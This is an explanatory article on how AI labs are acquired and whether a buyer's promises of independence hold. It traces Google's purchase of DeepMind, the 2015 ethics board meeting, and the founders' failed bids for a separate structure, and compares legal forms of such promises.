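# Acquisitions of AI labs and whether promised independence survives

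## How an AI lab changes hands and what a buyer can promise

An AI lab is a company that builds AI models, which is usually expensive and funded by outside investors. Several well-known labs began with a safety mission, a stated commitment to limit harm from their technology even if that meant less profit or slower progress. Some have since come under the control of a much larger company. Lawyers call it a change of control when the power to direct a company, or its people and technology, passes to someone else. Founders who care about the mission sometimes first obtain an independence promise, the buyer's assurance that the lab or a third party will control some decisions. For example, Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014. The value of such a promise depends considerably on its legal form and on who owns what after the deal.

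### Why labs sell, and why founders ask for terms

Few start-ups can raise enough money alone to train a leading model. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, put the cost of models then in training at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, quotes those figures. By October 2026 Anthropic was disclosing $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

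Labs also have to pay high salaries because few researchers have worked on the most advanced systems. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) cites press reports of individuals negotiating pay packages of $250 million. A start-up pays largely in shares that may never be worth anything, while Google or Meta can pay in cash and in shares that employees can sell at once. Fundraising helps only for a while, because each round sets a higher valuation that the next investors have to accept.

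A founder with a safety mission also has to worry that the directors of an ordinary company may feel bound to accept a high enough offer, whoever makes it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argued that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. The founder's bargaining power also drops sharply when the deal closes, because she can no longer refuse to sign and her main threat as an employee is to leave.

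### Three routes to control

The traditional way to acquire a lab is to buy all its shares. The lab's legal company survives as a wholly owned subsidiary, its staff keep their employment contracts, and its models stay where they are until the new owner chooses to move them. Investors receive money in proportion to their holdings (subject to any priority they negotiated), and the directors' duties to them end. Users keep their contracts with the same company, so the buyer takes on whatever that company owes them. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, US companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets and then wait up to thirty days before closing.

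In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. According to Hutchinson's *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (2026), the start-up keeps its legal form, its shareholders and its ownership of the models, because the licence is often non-exclusive, but loses the people who could improve them. Fridman lists licence payments from $380 million (Amazon to Covariant, a robotics start-up) to $2.7 billion (Google to Character.AI, a chatbot company). Much of that money goes to investors, in Hutchinson's view to buy off claims they might otherwise bring against the founders and directors for neglecting their duties. Investors' standard right to veto a sale does not usually help them, since legally there is no sale. According to Fridman, the shares of employees who stay behind often become worthless. Users remain customers of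 the depleted company, and the large company avoids the start-up's liabilities, according to a panel reported by Cornerstone Research.

Companies have generally treated these deals as exempt from US merger notification. Fridman disputes this, arguing that know-how is an asset like any other and that hiring the people who carry it amounts to acquiring it. The question is open. In January 2026 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, signalled closer scrutiny but offered no general rule, Mondaq reported. (British law asks whether there is a "relevant merger situation", a test that can reach such deals.)

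The remaining route is a large minority investment. FTC staff studied three: Microsoft's $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon's $8 billion in Anthropic and Google's $2.55 billion in Anthropic, as of January 2025. The lab keeps its company, staff and models, and its directors still owe their duties to all the shareholders. Investors gain influence through contracts. The labs committed to spend billions of the invested dollars on their investors' cloud services. At least one had to offer its models on its partner's cloud on a par with its own service, and at least one investor could see the lab's customer counts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Investors don't need votes for any of this. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg,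 Elon Musk* that Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares carry no votes except where required by law. Still, FTC staff found internal documents in which some of the companies recognised that the investor might one day buy the lab outright.

The routes can mix. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, in 2025 and hired its chief executive in the same deal.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

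No sale agreement can list every decision that will come up afterward, so economists call such contracts incomplete. The formal theory of who makes the unlisted decisions goes back to a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, which Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) considers the cornerstone of Hart's work on the subject. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner of an asset has residual control, the right to decide everything the contract does not settle.

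Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) illustrates the idea with a factory that buys the mine supplying its coal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mine's manager can spend 50 to treat the coal to suit the factory, which adds 100 in value. The two sides cannot describe the treatment well enough to put it in a contract, so they bargain afterwards. Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

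- If the manager owns the mine, he could sell the treated coal elsewhere for an extra 40, and the factory would get nothing from it. He receives 40 + ½(100 − 40) = 70, so the treatment is worth his while.
- If the factory owns the mine, it keeps the coal even when he walks out, and can get 60 of the 100 without him. He receives 0 + ½(100 − 60) = 20, and does not bother.

The coal and the people are the same in both cases, but who owns the mine determines who has the better fallback, and therefore who gives way. A founder who has sold her lab is like the manager who no longer owns the mine. If she leaves, the buyer keeps the models, the computers and the name.

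Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 by separating human assets from other assets. On their account, a company with few assets besides its people may turn out "rather flimsy", as a biography of Hart reproduced in *The Nobel Prize* (2025) puts it. This helps explain why a licence-and-hire deal can take most of an AI lab's value while the company continues to exist. It also means that a founder whose team would leave with her keeps some power after selling every share, at least until the buyer's own staff have learned the work.

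Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory. They argued that people who cannot describe future events can still write contracts that work as well as complete ones, provided they can foresee what those events would be worth to them. According to VoxEU, the argument was strong enough that Hart changed the direction of his own research. It seems less damaging for AI labs, because the contracts it calls for are elaborate and somebody would still have to enforce them against the lab's owner.

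### Six forms of promise

A buyer can promise independence in at least six ways. The table compares them on four questions, starting with the one that is usually weakest. A covenant is a binding promise in a contract to do or not do something after the deal closes.

| Form | Who holds it? | Who can enforce it? | What does a breach cost? | When does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody in particular | Rarely anyone, unless it misled investors or consumers | Reputation | When the buyer drops it |
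| Internal policy | The buyer's management | The same management | Protests and resignations | When management rewrites it |
| Covenant | The other party to the contract | That party, if it still exists and cares | Damages, or a court order to stop | On its end date, or when the parties amend it |
| Separate board | The board's members | The members, if they have legal powers and not just a right to advise | Publicity, or an invalid decision if the board's consent was necessary | When whoever appoints the members stops doing so |
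| Mission in the charter | The company's directors | Shareholders | Usually a lawsuit over how directors weighed the mission | When shareholders change the charter |
| Outsider's veto | A person or body independent of the buyer | The holder, in court | The buyer cannot lawfully go ahead | On the terms of the document that created it |

The table's order is rough. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" belongs at the top because it had no binding force, as ABC News noted, even though the company featured it in its 2004 prospectus. Further down, the details of a promise matter more than its label, so a narrow covenant with a large fixed payment for breach may hold better than a grand mission in a charter.

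A mission written into a company's charter is especially doubtful protection after a full purchase. The usual legal form for such a mission is the public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company, such as Anthropic, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty can help directors refuse a bad buyer, which is the problem in Gadinis's Twitter example. But Delaware law, under which Anthropic operates, lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors weigh those interests, not the public whom the mission is meant to benefit. Once a buyer owns all the shares, nobody else can bring that suit, and the buyer can remove the mission from the charter.

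Anthropic has added something closer to an outsider's power through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single special share that elects a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the arrangement, answer the four questions unusually fully in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees hold the power, choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The share has no expiry date, but a supermajority of shareholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If the 2023 terms still hold, the trust can best resist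 a takeover before it happens, through directors who refuse to approve a merger. A buyer that had gathered nearly all the voting shares could presumably meet the supermajority and amend the arrangement.

### When the buyer controls both signatures

Founders may try to protect a lab's independence through a contract between the lab and its new parent. Legally, this is an agreement between two companies, but the parent, as sole shareholder, appoints and removes the lab's directors. If the parent breaks the contract, those directors must decide whether to sue the company that appointed them. If the parent would rather avoid a breach, it can have them sign an amendment. Signing would not necessarily violate their duties, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko v. Panhandle* (1988) that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the interests of the parent and its shareholders.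 The contract can still slow the parent down and embarrass it, but it reliably binds the parent only if someone outside the parent's control can block changes and go to court.

The sale agreement has a different weakness. The selling shareholders are genuine counterparties, but they have been paid and are no longer involved. Users, employees and the public did not sign the agreement. English and US law let outsiders enforce a contract clearly intended to give them rights, but merger agreements commonly include a clause ruling this out. Sellers could bargain for an exception, though legal scholars who have studied sale agreements find that sellers rarely secure much for anyone besides shareholders and executives.

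### One clause over five years

In a hypothetical sale, the shareholders of an AI lab, Alder, sell the whole company to a software group, Brock, for $900 million. At the founder's insistence, the agreement includes a covenant, with no end date, that Brock will not use Alder's models to identify people in camera footage.

In the first year Brock has no customer for such a product. Keeping the promise costs nothing, and it helps with recruitment.

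In the second year Brock moves Alder's researchers into its own AI division, where a mixed team trains a new model using code from both companies. The agreement does not define "Alder's models," and Brock's lawyers decide that the new model falls outside the clause. Their decision stands unless somebody challenges it.

In the third year, a border agency offers $300 million a year for face identification. The older models are still the best at it, so Brock wants to remove the clause. If its counterparty is Alder, a director whom Brock appointed signs the amendment. If the counterparty is the group of former shareholders, Brock must find the representative who acted for them at the sale, and that person's role may well have ended when Brock paid the last instalment of the price.

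The founder learns of the plan in the fourth year and threatens to resign with twenty colleagues. Brock worries more about this threat than about the covenant, so it offers her a panel, chaired by a Brock executive, to review each sensitive contract. She accepts, giving up the covenant in exchange for an internal policy.

Brock signs with the agency in the fifth year, after a favourable review. One former shareholder considers suing, but he would struggle to show any financial loss because he was paid in full five years earlier. A judge might still order Brock to stop, though the shareholder would be paying for a lawsuit that benefits strangers. The people in the footage have no contract with anyone.

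Better drafting would have changed much of this. The clause could have covered any model built with Alder's code, and made an independent foundation a party to the agreement, with money for lawyers, a right to seek a court order and a veto over amendments. But Brock would also have noticed the stronger terms. Suppose it had estimated a one in ten chance of wanting this business, and valued the business at $300 million a year for ten years. Giving up the option permanently would then have cost it an expected $300 million, before accounting for discounting and the expenses of doing the work. Alder's shareholders might have had to accept up to a third less for their company.

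## Google's purchase of DeepMind and its ethics board, 2014 to 2015

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. They also thought such a machine could be dangerous. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), they wrote that they had spent years urging people to think seriously about the safety and ethics of AI.

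Their worries helped them raise money. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher known for warning about superintelligent machines, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Elon Musk invested $5 million after Hassabis persuaded him that AI could threaten humanity. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk wanted the stake so he could monitor DeepMind's work.

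### Why DeepMind sold, and for how much

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would remain independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students auctioned their services to technology companies. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million, nearly twenty times what Thiel's firm had first invested in DeepMind. Hassabis concluded from the auction that he had to sell DeepMind. Google could also supply the computing power it needed.

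Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. Its founders set two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee AGI. Metz and colleagues found that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but rejected the conditions. DeepMind went to Google. The founders therefore appear to have given up some money to secure these promises, and they negotiated while they could still refuse to sell.

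Musk tried to stop the sale when he heard about it at the end of 2013. He and the investor Luke Nosek looked for financing, and during a party in Los Angeles they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, who had dismissed Musk's fears about AI. Musk's complaint was about who would hold residual control, and a promise from Google would not have changed that. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. It bought all of DeepMind, so Musk made a profit but lost whatever influence his shares had given him.

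Google confirmed the deal but not the price, and the reported figures vary widely:

- $400 million, from the technology site Re/code, as quoted by Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*
- £400 million, from The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014)
- more than $600 million, from 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*, a post about a profile of Hassabis in MIT Technology Review
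- $500 million, from Fortune (2023)
- $650 million, from Metz and colleagues, who describe it as Google's offer

Some of these figures agree when converted to the same currency. At the exchange rate of the time, about $1.65 to the pound, £400 million was $660 million. Re/code's $400 million figure could be the same number with the wrong currency sign, though Re/code may have had different information. A price of around $650 million seems most likely.

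### What Google promised

The sale agreement does not appear to be public. Outsiders know about its terms only from participants and journalists, whose accounts differ in ways that would matter in court.

The ban on military use has the best support. Almost two years after the sale, Hassabis told an audience that DeepMind had "already ruled out" military and intelligence applications, according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*. He could have meant a term of the sale or DeepMind's own earlier policy. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes a clearer remark in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. There Hassabis says the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would go to military or intelligence use. This remark is the closest thing to documentary evidence because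 it is a participant's description of the contract.

Press reports differ on what the ban covered. Mizroch (2015), in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*, says it covered military and intelligence purposes, while Metz and colleagues mention only military ones. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes a pledge against "military or weapons purposes" and adds that the pledge "is no more". Under the narrower versions, Google could have sold DeepMind's software to a civilian spy agency. It is even less clear that the ban covered surveillance, because a police force or a private company can watch people without doing intelligence work in the usual sense. Invezz (2021) mentions surveillance, but in rules that DeepMind's founders had drafted, not in a promise from Google.

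The evidence for an ethics board is also good, although sources give it different names. Mizroch reported that DeepMind had made an "ethics and safety board" a condition of the sale. Hassabis spoke of an "ethics committee" and said that he had chosen Google partly because its leaders liked the idea. Isaacson calls it a "safety council" that Page agreed to create with Musk as a member. More importantly, the sources disagree about its independence. Metz and colleagues report that the founders demanded an independent board, whereas according to the 9to5Google headline, Hassabis was setting one up "inside Google". Its purpose was unclear to outsiders from the beginning. Within weeks of the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* whether it was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction.

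The supposed promise that DeepMind could keep working from London has the weakest evidence behind it. DeepMind did stay there, and by mid-2015 it had about 140 researchers in a new building at King's Cross. But Metz and colleagues list only two conditions, and neither concerns location. Google may have given an informal assurance, or it may just have seen no reason to move a team it had paid so much to acquire.

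### The reported review agreement

In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that Google and DeepMind had made a much stronger commitment, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, signed in the year before the acquisition. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* quotes the central passages. The agreement was to prevent Google from "unilaterally taking control of the company's intellectual property" and give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

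Hodson attributed his account of the contract to one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, who said that the contract was not a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large claim, although the contract's precise title suggests that the source had seen the document or worked with people who had.

The board's membership is also uncertain. 9to5Google repeated a rumour that all three founders were members, while Futurism, summarising the same article, described a board controlled by Hassabis and his original team. Such a board would protect the lab from Google, but it would lack the independence from the lab that the founders had reportedly demanded in the sale talks. It also doesn't resemble the group that met in 2015, which included both Google's most senior people and outsiders. Perhaps there were two bodies,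 or one body whose membership Google and DeepMind never settled.

Suppose that the contract exists and Hodson's source described it correctly. It would still have two serious gaps.

The board gains control only when DeepMind creates AGI. Until then, Google has an owner's ordinary rights over everything the lab makes, including systems that are dangerous but not general. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AGI, so if the contract neither defines the term nor says who decides, Google can keep claiming that DeepMind hasn't created it yet.

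The other gap is that Google came to control both parties to the contract. The companies were separate when they reportedly signed it, but a few months later Google owned DeepMind and could appoint its directors. The contract's "solid legal backing" would therefore depend on whether the founders or some outsider could enforce it in their own names. The founders spent years after the sale trying to negotiate a separate legal structure, which suggests they did not believe they already had secure control of the technology they cared about most.

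### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board is known to have met once, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller reprint of the New York Times investigation, cites three people familiar with the meeting. Page attended with Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, and Eric Schmidt, its chairman. DeepMind's founders were also there, as were Musk, Reid Hoffman (an investor who had worked with Musk at PayPal) and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

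The founders said they were pressing ahead with their research and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned about disinformation and argued that the public would blame Google when AI replaced large numbers of jobs. He thought Google would have to share its wealth, through a universal basic income, with people who could no longer find work. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

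Neither ABS News Service nor Isaacson mentions a vote or a decision. The disagreement between Musk and the Google executives was deep, but it probably was not the main reason for the lack of one. Suleyman was asking Google to distribute its profits differently, which no board overseeing AGI could have ordered. DeepMind had no AGI to control, and nobody is reported to have brought the members a product or contract to approve or block. The meeting was a discussion among people with strong opinions, and a board with real powers might also have ended it without a decision, given that agenda.

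Musk concluded, in cruder terms, that the council was basically worthless. He had also fallen out with Page, who had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Isaacson places that argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before the sale, while the New York Times places it at a party in July 2015. Musk also dated it to 2015 when he testified in court, according to Fortune (2026). If the later date is right, Musk hosted the board's first meeting about a month after his friendship with Page, the buyer's chief executive, had ended. Isaacson also has the board meeting before Musk spoke to President Obama about AI in May 2015, which conflicts with the August date. The newspaper's chronology is more convincing because it gives an exact date and has three sources.

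### How OpenAI ended the arrangement

A few weeks after the July party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, and several AI researchers. The dinner led to OpenAI, which they founded late in 2015 as a non-profit rival to Google. Musk therefore attended a confidential briefing on DeepMind's work at about the same time as he was planning a competitor. Musk, Hoffman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so within months at least two of the board's outside members were backing a rival.

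OpenAI also recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of the graduate students Google had hired through Hinton's auction, offering him a salary of $1.9 million and a large starting bonus. According to Fortune, Musk recalled that Page "felt betrayed" and refused to see him anymore.

The ethics board never met again, according to ABS News Service, which gives no reason. An obvious one is that DeepMind could hardly keep describing its plans to people who were funding its competitor, OpenAI. The board's failure also seems to have encouraged Musk to start OpenAI. According to Isaacson, Musk began holding dinners on how to counter Google because he thought the board was useless. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he told a jury in 2026 that he had wanted to keep companies like Google from being the only ones to control AI. He was suing OpenAI over its departure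 from its original purpose, so he had a reason to stress that purpose, but his 2013 attempt to stop the DeepMind sale supports his account.

### Secrecy and the bodies that followed

Google kept the board's membership secret even before the board met. In mid-2015 Suleyman would not tell journalists who sat on it, who chose them, how it would work or what powers it would have. "We will make it public in due course," he said, according to Mizroch. He added that he had made the case for openness to Page, and that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". Google had been more open a year earlier, when it set up a panel on the European "right to be forgotten" with public members and open meetings, though two Google executives led it.

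DeepMind launched a research unit called Ethics & Society in 2017. The company said that all uses of AI should "remain under meaningful human control" and that finding out what this meant in practice would take "rigorous scientific inquiry", as AFP's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) reported. The unit's job was to study such questions. A research unit can embarrass its employer by publishing awkward findings, but that doesn't give it the right to stop a project. (DeepMind also appointed outside reviewers for its health work, who had a narrower subject and more freedom to publish.)

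After employees protested against an AI contract with the Pentagon, Google set up a small internal group to vet particular projects, according to Turner and Bergen (2019). This group at least looked at real decisions before Google made them. But its authority came from management, so management could change the arrangement.

In 2019 Google also tried an outside council. It was to have eight members and meet four times that year to consider issues such as military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that Google cancelled it after little more than a week, amid a dispute over several members. Its role was to consider concerns, so Google could have ignored its advice even if the council had survived.

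Hassabis told staff in 2021 that the talks about a more autonomous structure had failed. According to Invezz, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Google executives could presumably stop a project, so this board may have had more practical power than any of the others. But it could not protect DeepMind's independence from Google, because most of its members worked for Google.

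### Faults of design and faults of the buyer

The 2015 board does badly on all four questions from the comparison of promises above. It is unclear who held the promise, and therefore who could have enforced it. DeepMind's founders had asked for the promise, but they became Google employees, and the outside members had no known right to call a meeting or see a document. The founders might have had a claim under the sale agreement, if it covered the board, but they would have had to sue their own employer. Hassabis later told his biographer that he had first wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work without anyone's goodwill, and had then decided to put his energy into building trust with Google. Turner quotes the remark critically, but it also helps explain why nobody insisted on a second meeting.

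A breach had few consequences for Google because the public did not know who was on the board or how often it was supposed to meet, so nobody outside could tell that it had stopped meeting. The board met once, in 2015, and newspapers did not report that meeting in detail until 2023. The board has no known end date because it lapsed when people stopped arranging meetings.

Some of this was bad design, for which the founders share responsibility. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* lists five design choices: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making (including whether decisions are binding), and resources. The DeepMind board had a broad responsibility for AGI and some famous members, but the members were poorly chosen, and the other choices were either never made or never disclosed. Musk had just tried to stop the sale and had invested in DeepMind to keep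 an eye on it. Page, Brin and Schmidt ran the company that the board was supposed to check. With these members, the outsiders would have needed binding votes to have any influence, and Google would have needed strict conflict-of-interest rules before it could safely tell them anything.

Google's failures came after Musk left for a rival. His departure was a good reason to remove him, and perhaps Hoffman, but not to abandon the board. Google could have appointed other outsiders and published the board's powers, as Suleyman had said it would. The board was easy to neglect because no outsider had the right to convene it or fill an empty seat, but Google still chose not to fix the design.

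Google's promise of an ethics board was easiest to keep in 2015, when DeepMind had no AGI and Google had no reported plan that the board might have blocked. Keeping the board would have taken a few days a year and some awkward conversations. In Google's defense, AGI seemed remote to most researchers at the time, and a board with nothing to decide can waste everyone's time. The founders may also have agreed to let the board go while they pursued something stronger.

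## DeepMind's negotiations for independence, 2015 to 2023

After the sale, DeepMind's founders spent about six years trying to recover some of the control they had sold. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, describes their talks with Google, code-named Project Mario. The book's publicity advertises "unprecedented access", so it is probably a better guide to what the founders wanted than to why Google refused. Parmy Olson reported the outline in The Wall Street Journal in 2021. Her account supports Mallaby's on the main points: the founders wanted a structure like a non-profit's, told their staff to expect a separation, and never got either.

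### The Alphabet plan and the 3-3-3 board

On 10 August 2015, four days before the ethics board met at SpaceX, Google announced a new parent company called Alphabet, and DeepMind's founders saw a chance for more independence. Google would keep search, advertising and Android, with Sundar Pichai as chief executive. Larry Page would run Alphabet, which would also own separate companies for more speculative work such as self-driving cars. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of those companies.

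That would have taken DeepMind out of Pichai's organisation, but Alphabet would still have owned all of it. To limit Alphabet's control, the two sides discussed a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Each side would have needed two of the independents to win a disputed vote. Directors can also make binding decisions, which the people who met at SpaceX apparently could not do.

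Control of the board would have depended largely on who picked the independent directors, since two reliable allies among them would have given either side a majority. Alphabet's ownership was a bigger problem. Under British company law, a majority shareholder can remove a director at any time, whatever the director's contract says. Alphabet could therefore have replaced every director it had not chosen, unless it had promised someone outside the group that it would not.

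By 2016 the negotiations had produced a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points written before lawyers draft the contracts. Term sheets are not usually legally binding, and English courts do not enforce an agreement merely to keep negotiating. The founders had written evidence of what Alphabet might accept, but probably no legal remedy if Alphabet changed its mind.

Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products, which made DeepMind a poor fit for Alphabet's collection of speculative ventures. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, also opposed a separation, according to people familiar with the talks. Alphabet's executives pointed out that a self-driving car company could expect many customers, whereas DeepMind had only Google.

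DeepMind's success made this objection harder to answer. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. The win made the founders famous, so losing them would have embarrassed Google more, and it gave Google a better idea of what it would be giving up.

### Plan B and Reid Hoffman's pledge

As a fallback, the founders also sought $5 billion from outside Google. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the ethics board and helped fund OpenAI, pledged $1 billion.

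The $5 billion fund was large for a research lab at the time, though perhaps less so than it seems. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). At that rate the fund would have lasted about seven and a half years, and Hoffman's share a year and a half. DeepMind's losses would have been larger without its income, which came from other parts of Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would also have had to buy computing, quite possibly from Google.

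Before Hoffman's pledge, the founders could only complain if Google turned them down. With even a fifth of the money promised, they could plausibly say they had an alternative, which might improve Google's offer whether or not they left.

### A company without shareholders

The most ambitious proposal was to turn DeepMind into a company that nobody could own, which the founders called a global interest company. The term had no legal meaning, but it resembles "community interest company", a British type of company that must use its assets for a community's benefit. Legally, DeepMind would have become a company limited by guarantee, a form common among British charities and clubs. Such a company has no shares for a buyer to acquire. Instead it has members, who each promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. DeepMind would have paid no dividends, so any surplus would have stayed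 in the lab.

The directors would have owed their duties to a charter setting out the mission. English law allows this. Directors must normally promote a company's success for the benefit of its members, but if the company exists for another purpose, they must pursue that purpose instead. The founders were therefore asking for considerably more than a public benefit corporation, which still has shareholders to satisfy. According to Olson's sources, they reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build.

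Even with the shares abolished, control would have depended on who the members were. Members of a company limited by guarantee can usually dismiss its directors, and a large enough majority can rewrite its rules. Little would have changed if Alphabet had held most of the members' votes, and the founders would have answered to nobody if they had held them instead. The plan needed members independent of both, and a charter precise enough for a judge to apply. Even then, the public could not have sued over a breach.

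Google would have exchanged its shares for a contract. Olson reported that Alphabet was to keep funding DeepMind and receive an exclusive licence to its technology, on condition that it respected certain ethical limits, such as not using the technology for weapons or surveillance. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this would have reversed the sale. Google would have had the rights listed in the licence, and DeepMind's board would have had residual control, including over any invention nobody had foreseen when the licence was written.

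The proposal therefore did better than the 2014 promises on the question of who could enforce them. If Google had wanted to cross a red line, it would have had to persuade a company whose directors it could not replace, or risk being sued by one. But DeepMind would still have depended on Google for money, and a lab that needs next year's payment may hesitate to sue the company that makes it. (OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, was having its own dispute in 2017 over what structure could attract enough money.)

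### The split and the announcement at Aviemore

In 2017 the talks turned to splitting DeepMind. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out among the options DeepMind's leaders put forward. A split could in principle have met Pichai's objection, because Google would have kept the people who improved its products, and the researchers working towards AGI would have left with their charter.

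Splitting DeepMind would have been difficult because the same research often serves both purposes. DeepMind published WaveNet, a speech-generation system, as research in 2016, and a year later Google was using it for the voice of its Assistant. Nobody could have said in advance which half of the lab such a project belonged in. A split would also have left the independent half with most of the costs and little to sell, at least until it built something Google wanted to license.

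DeepMind's leaders announced the separation to their staff that year, at a retreat in Aviemore in the Scottish Highlands, before Google had signed a binding agreement. The leaders may have believed the deal was nearly done. An announcement can also work as a bargaining tactic, since disappointed researchers might resign if the deal fell through, which would hurt Google as well as DeepMind.

If it was a tactic, it was risky, because Hassabis and Suleyman had staked their credibility on a separation that only Google could grant. Every month without one would have given employees reason to doubt them. Google already had control and had made no promise to the staff, so it had little to lose by letting the talks continue.

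### Fifteen billion dollars over ten years

The talks continued after the announcement and led to another term sheet in 2018, under which DeepMind would receive $15 billion over ten years. This was about 23 times the probable purchase price of $650 million. It averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss.

Alphabet could afford to fund DeepMind for ten years. The annual payment would have been about 5% of Alphabet's 2018 profit of $30.7 billion, and the company was going to spend much of the payment on DeepMind anyway. It had to decide whether to commit the funding while giving up the right to direct the lab. A company that owns a lab can cut the budget when the research disappoints or move the staff when priorities change. If DeepMind were independent, Alphabet could have done neither during the ten years unless the contract allowed it.

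A long funding commitment was equally important to the founders. If Google could stop paying whenever it liked, DeepMind's directors would be legally independent but still have a strong practical reason to do as Google wished. Ten years of guaranteed money would have let them refuse without losing their funding, at least until the last few years, when they would have had to start thinking about renewal.

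The term sheet fell through and never became a binding contract. Talks continued, and Olson reported that DeepMind registered new companies in Britain in 2019 in anticipation of a separation. Registering a company costs very little, so the registrations are better evidence of the founders' hopes than of Google's intentions.

### Why the founders could not simply leave

The founders were negotiating with Google, which owned nearly everything they had made. DeepMind's patents, code and trained models belonged to Google's subsidiary, as did new work, because English law generally gives an employer the inventions and software that employees produce as part of their job. Even the review agreement that Hodson described in *DeepMind and Google* would have given the founders no right to take their current research with them.

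The founders had also accepted restrictions on what they could do after leaving. A non-compete clause stops someone from joining or starting a rival for a period, and a non-solicit clause stops them from recruiting former colleagues. English courts enforce such clauses only as far as they reasonably protect a legitimate interest. The courts are more lenient towards restrictions that a seller accepts in the sale of a business, because the seller has usually received a good price for the promise. Restrictions in an employment contract tend to run from the day the employee leaves, so the founders could not necessarily have escaped them by waiting.

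(California refuses to enforce most employee non-competes, which helps explain why researchers there move so easily between rivals. DeepMind was in London.)

The non-solicit clause was probably the more serious obstacle. Hassabis could have found other work alone, but Plan B required a team, and Google could have treated a coordinated departure as evidence that someone had organised it. Google might also have accused those who left of taking confidential information, which is hard to disprove when people remember years of unpublished results. Even if the founders had eventually won, their investors would have spent the first year or two paying lawyers without knowing whether a judge would stop the project.

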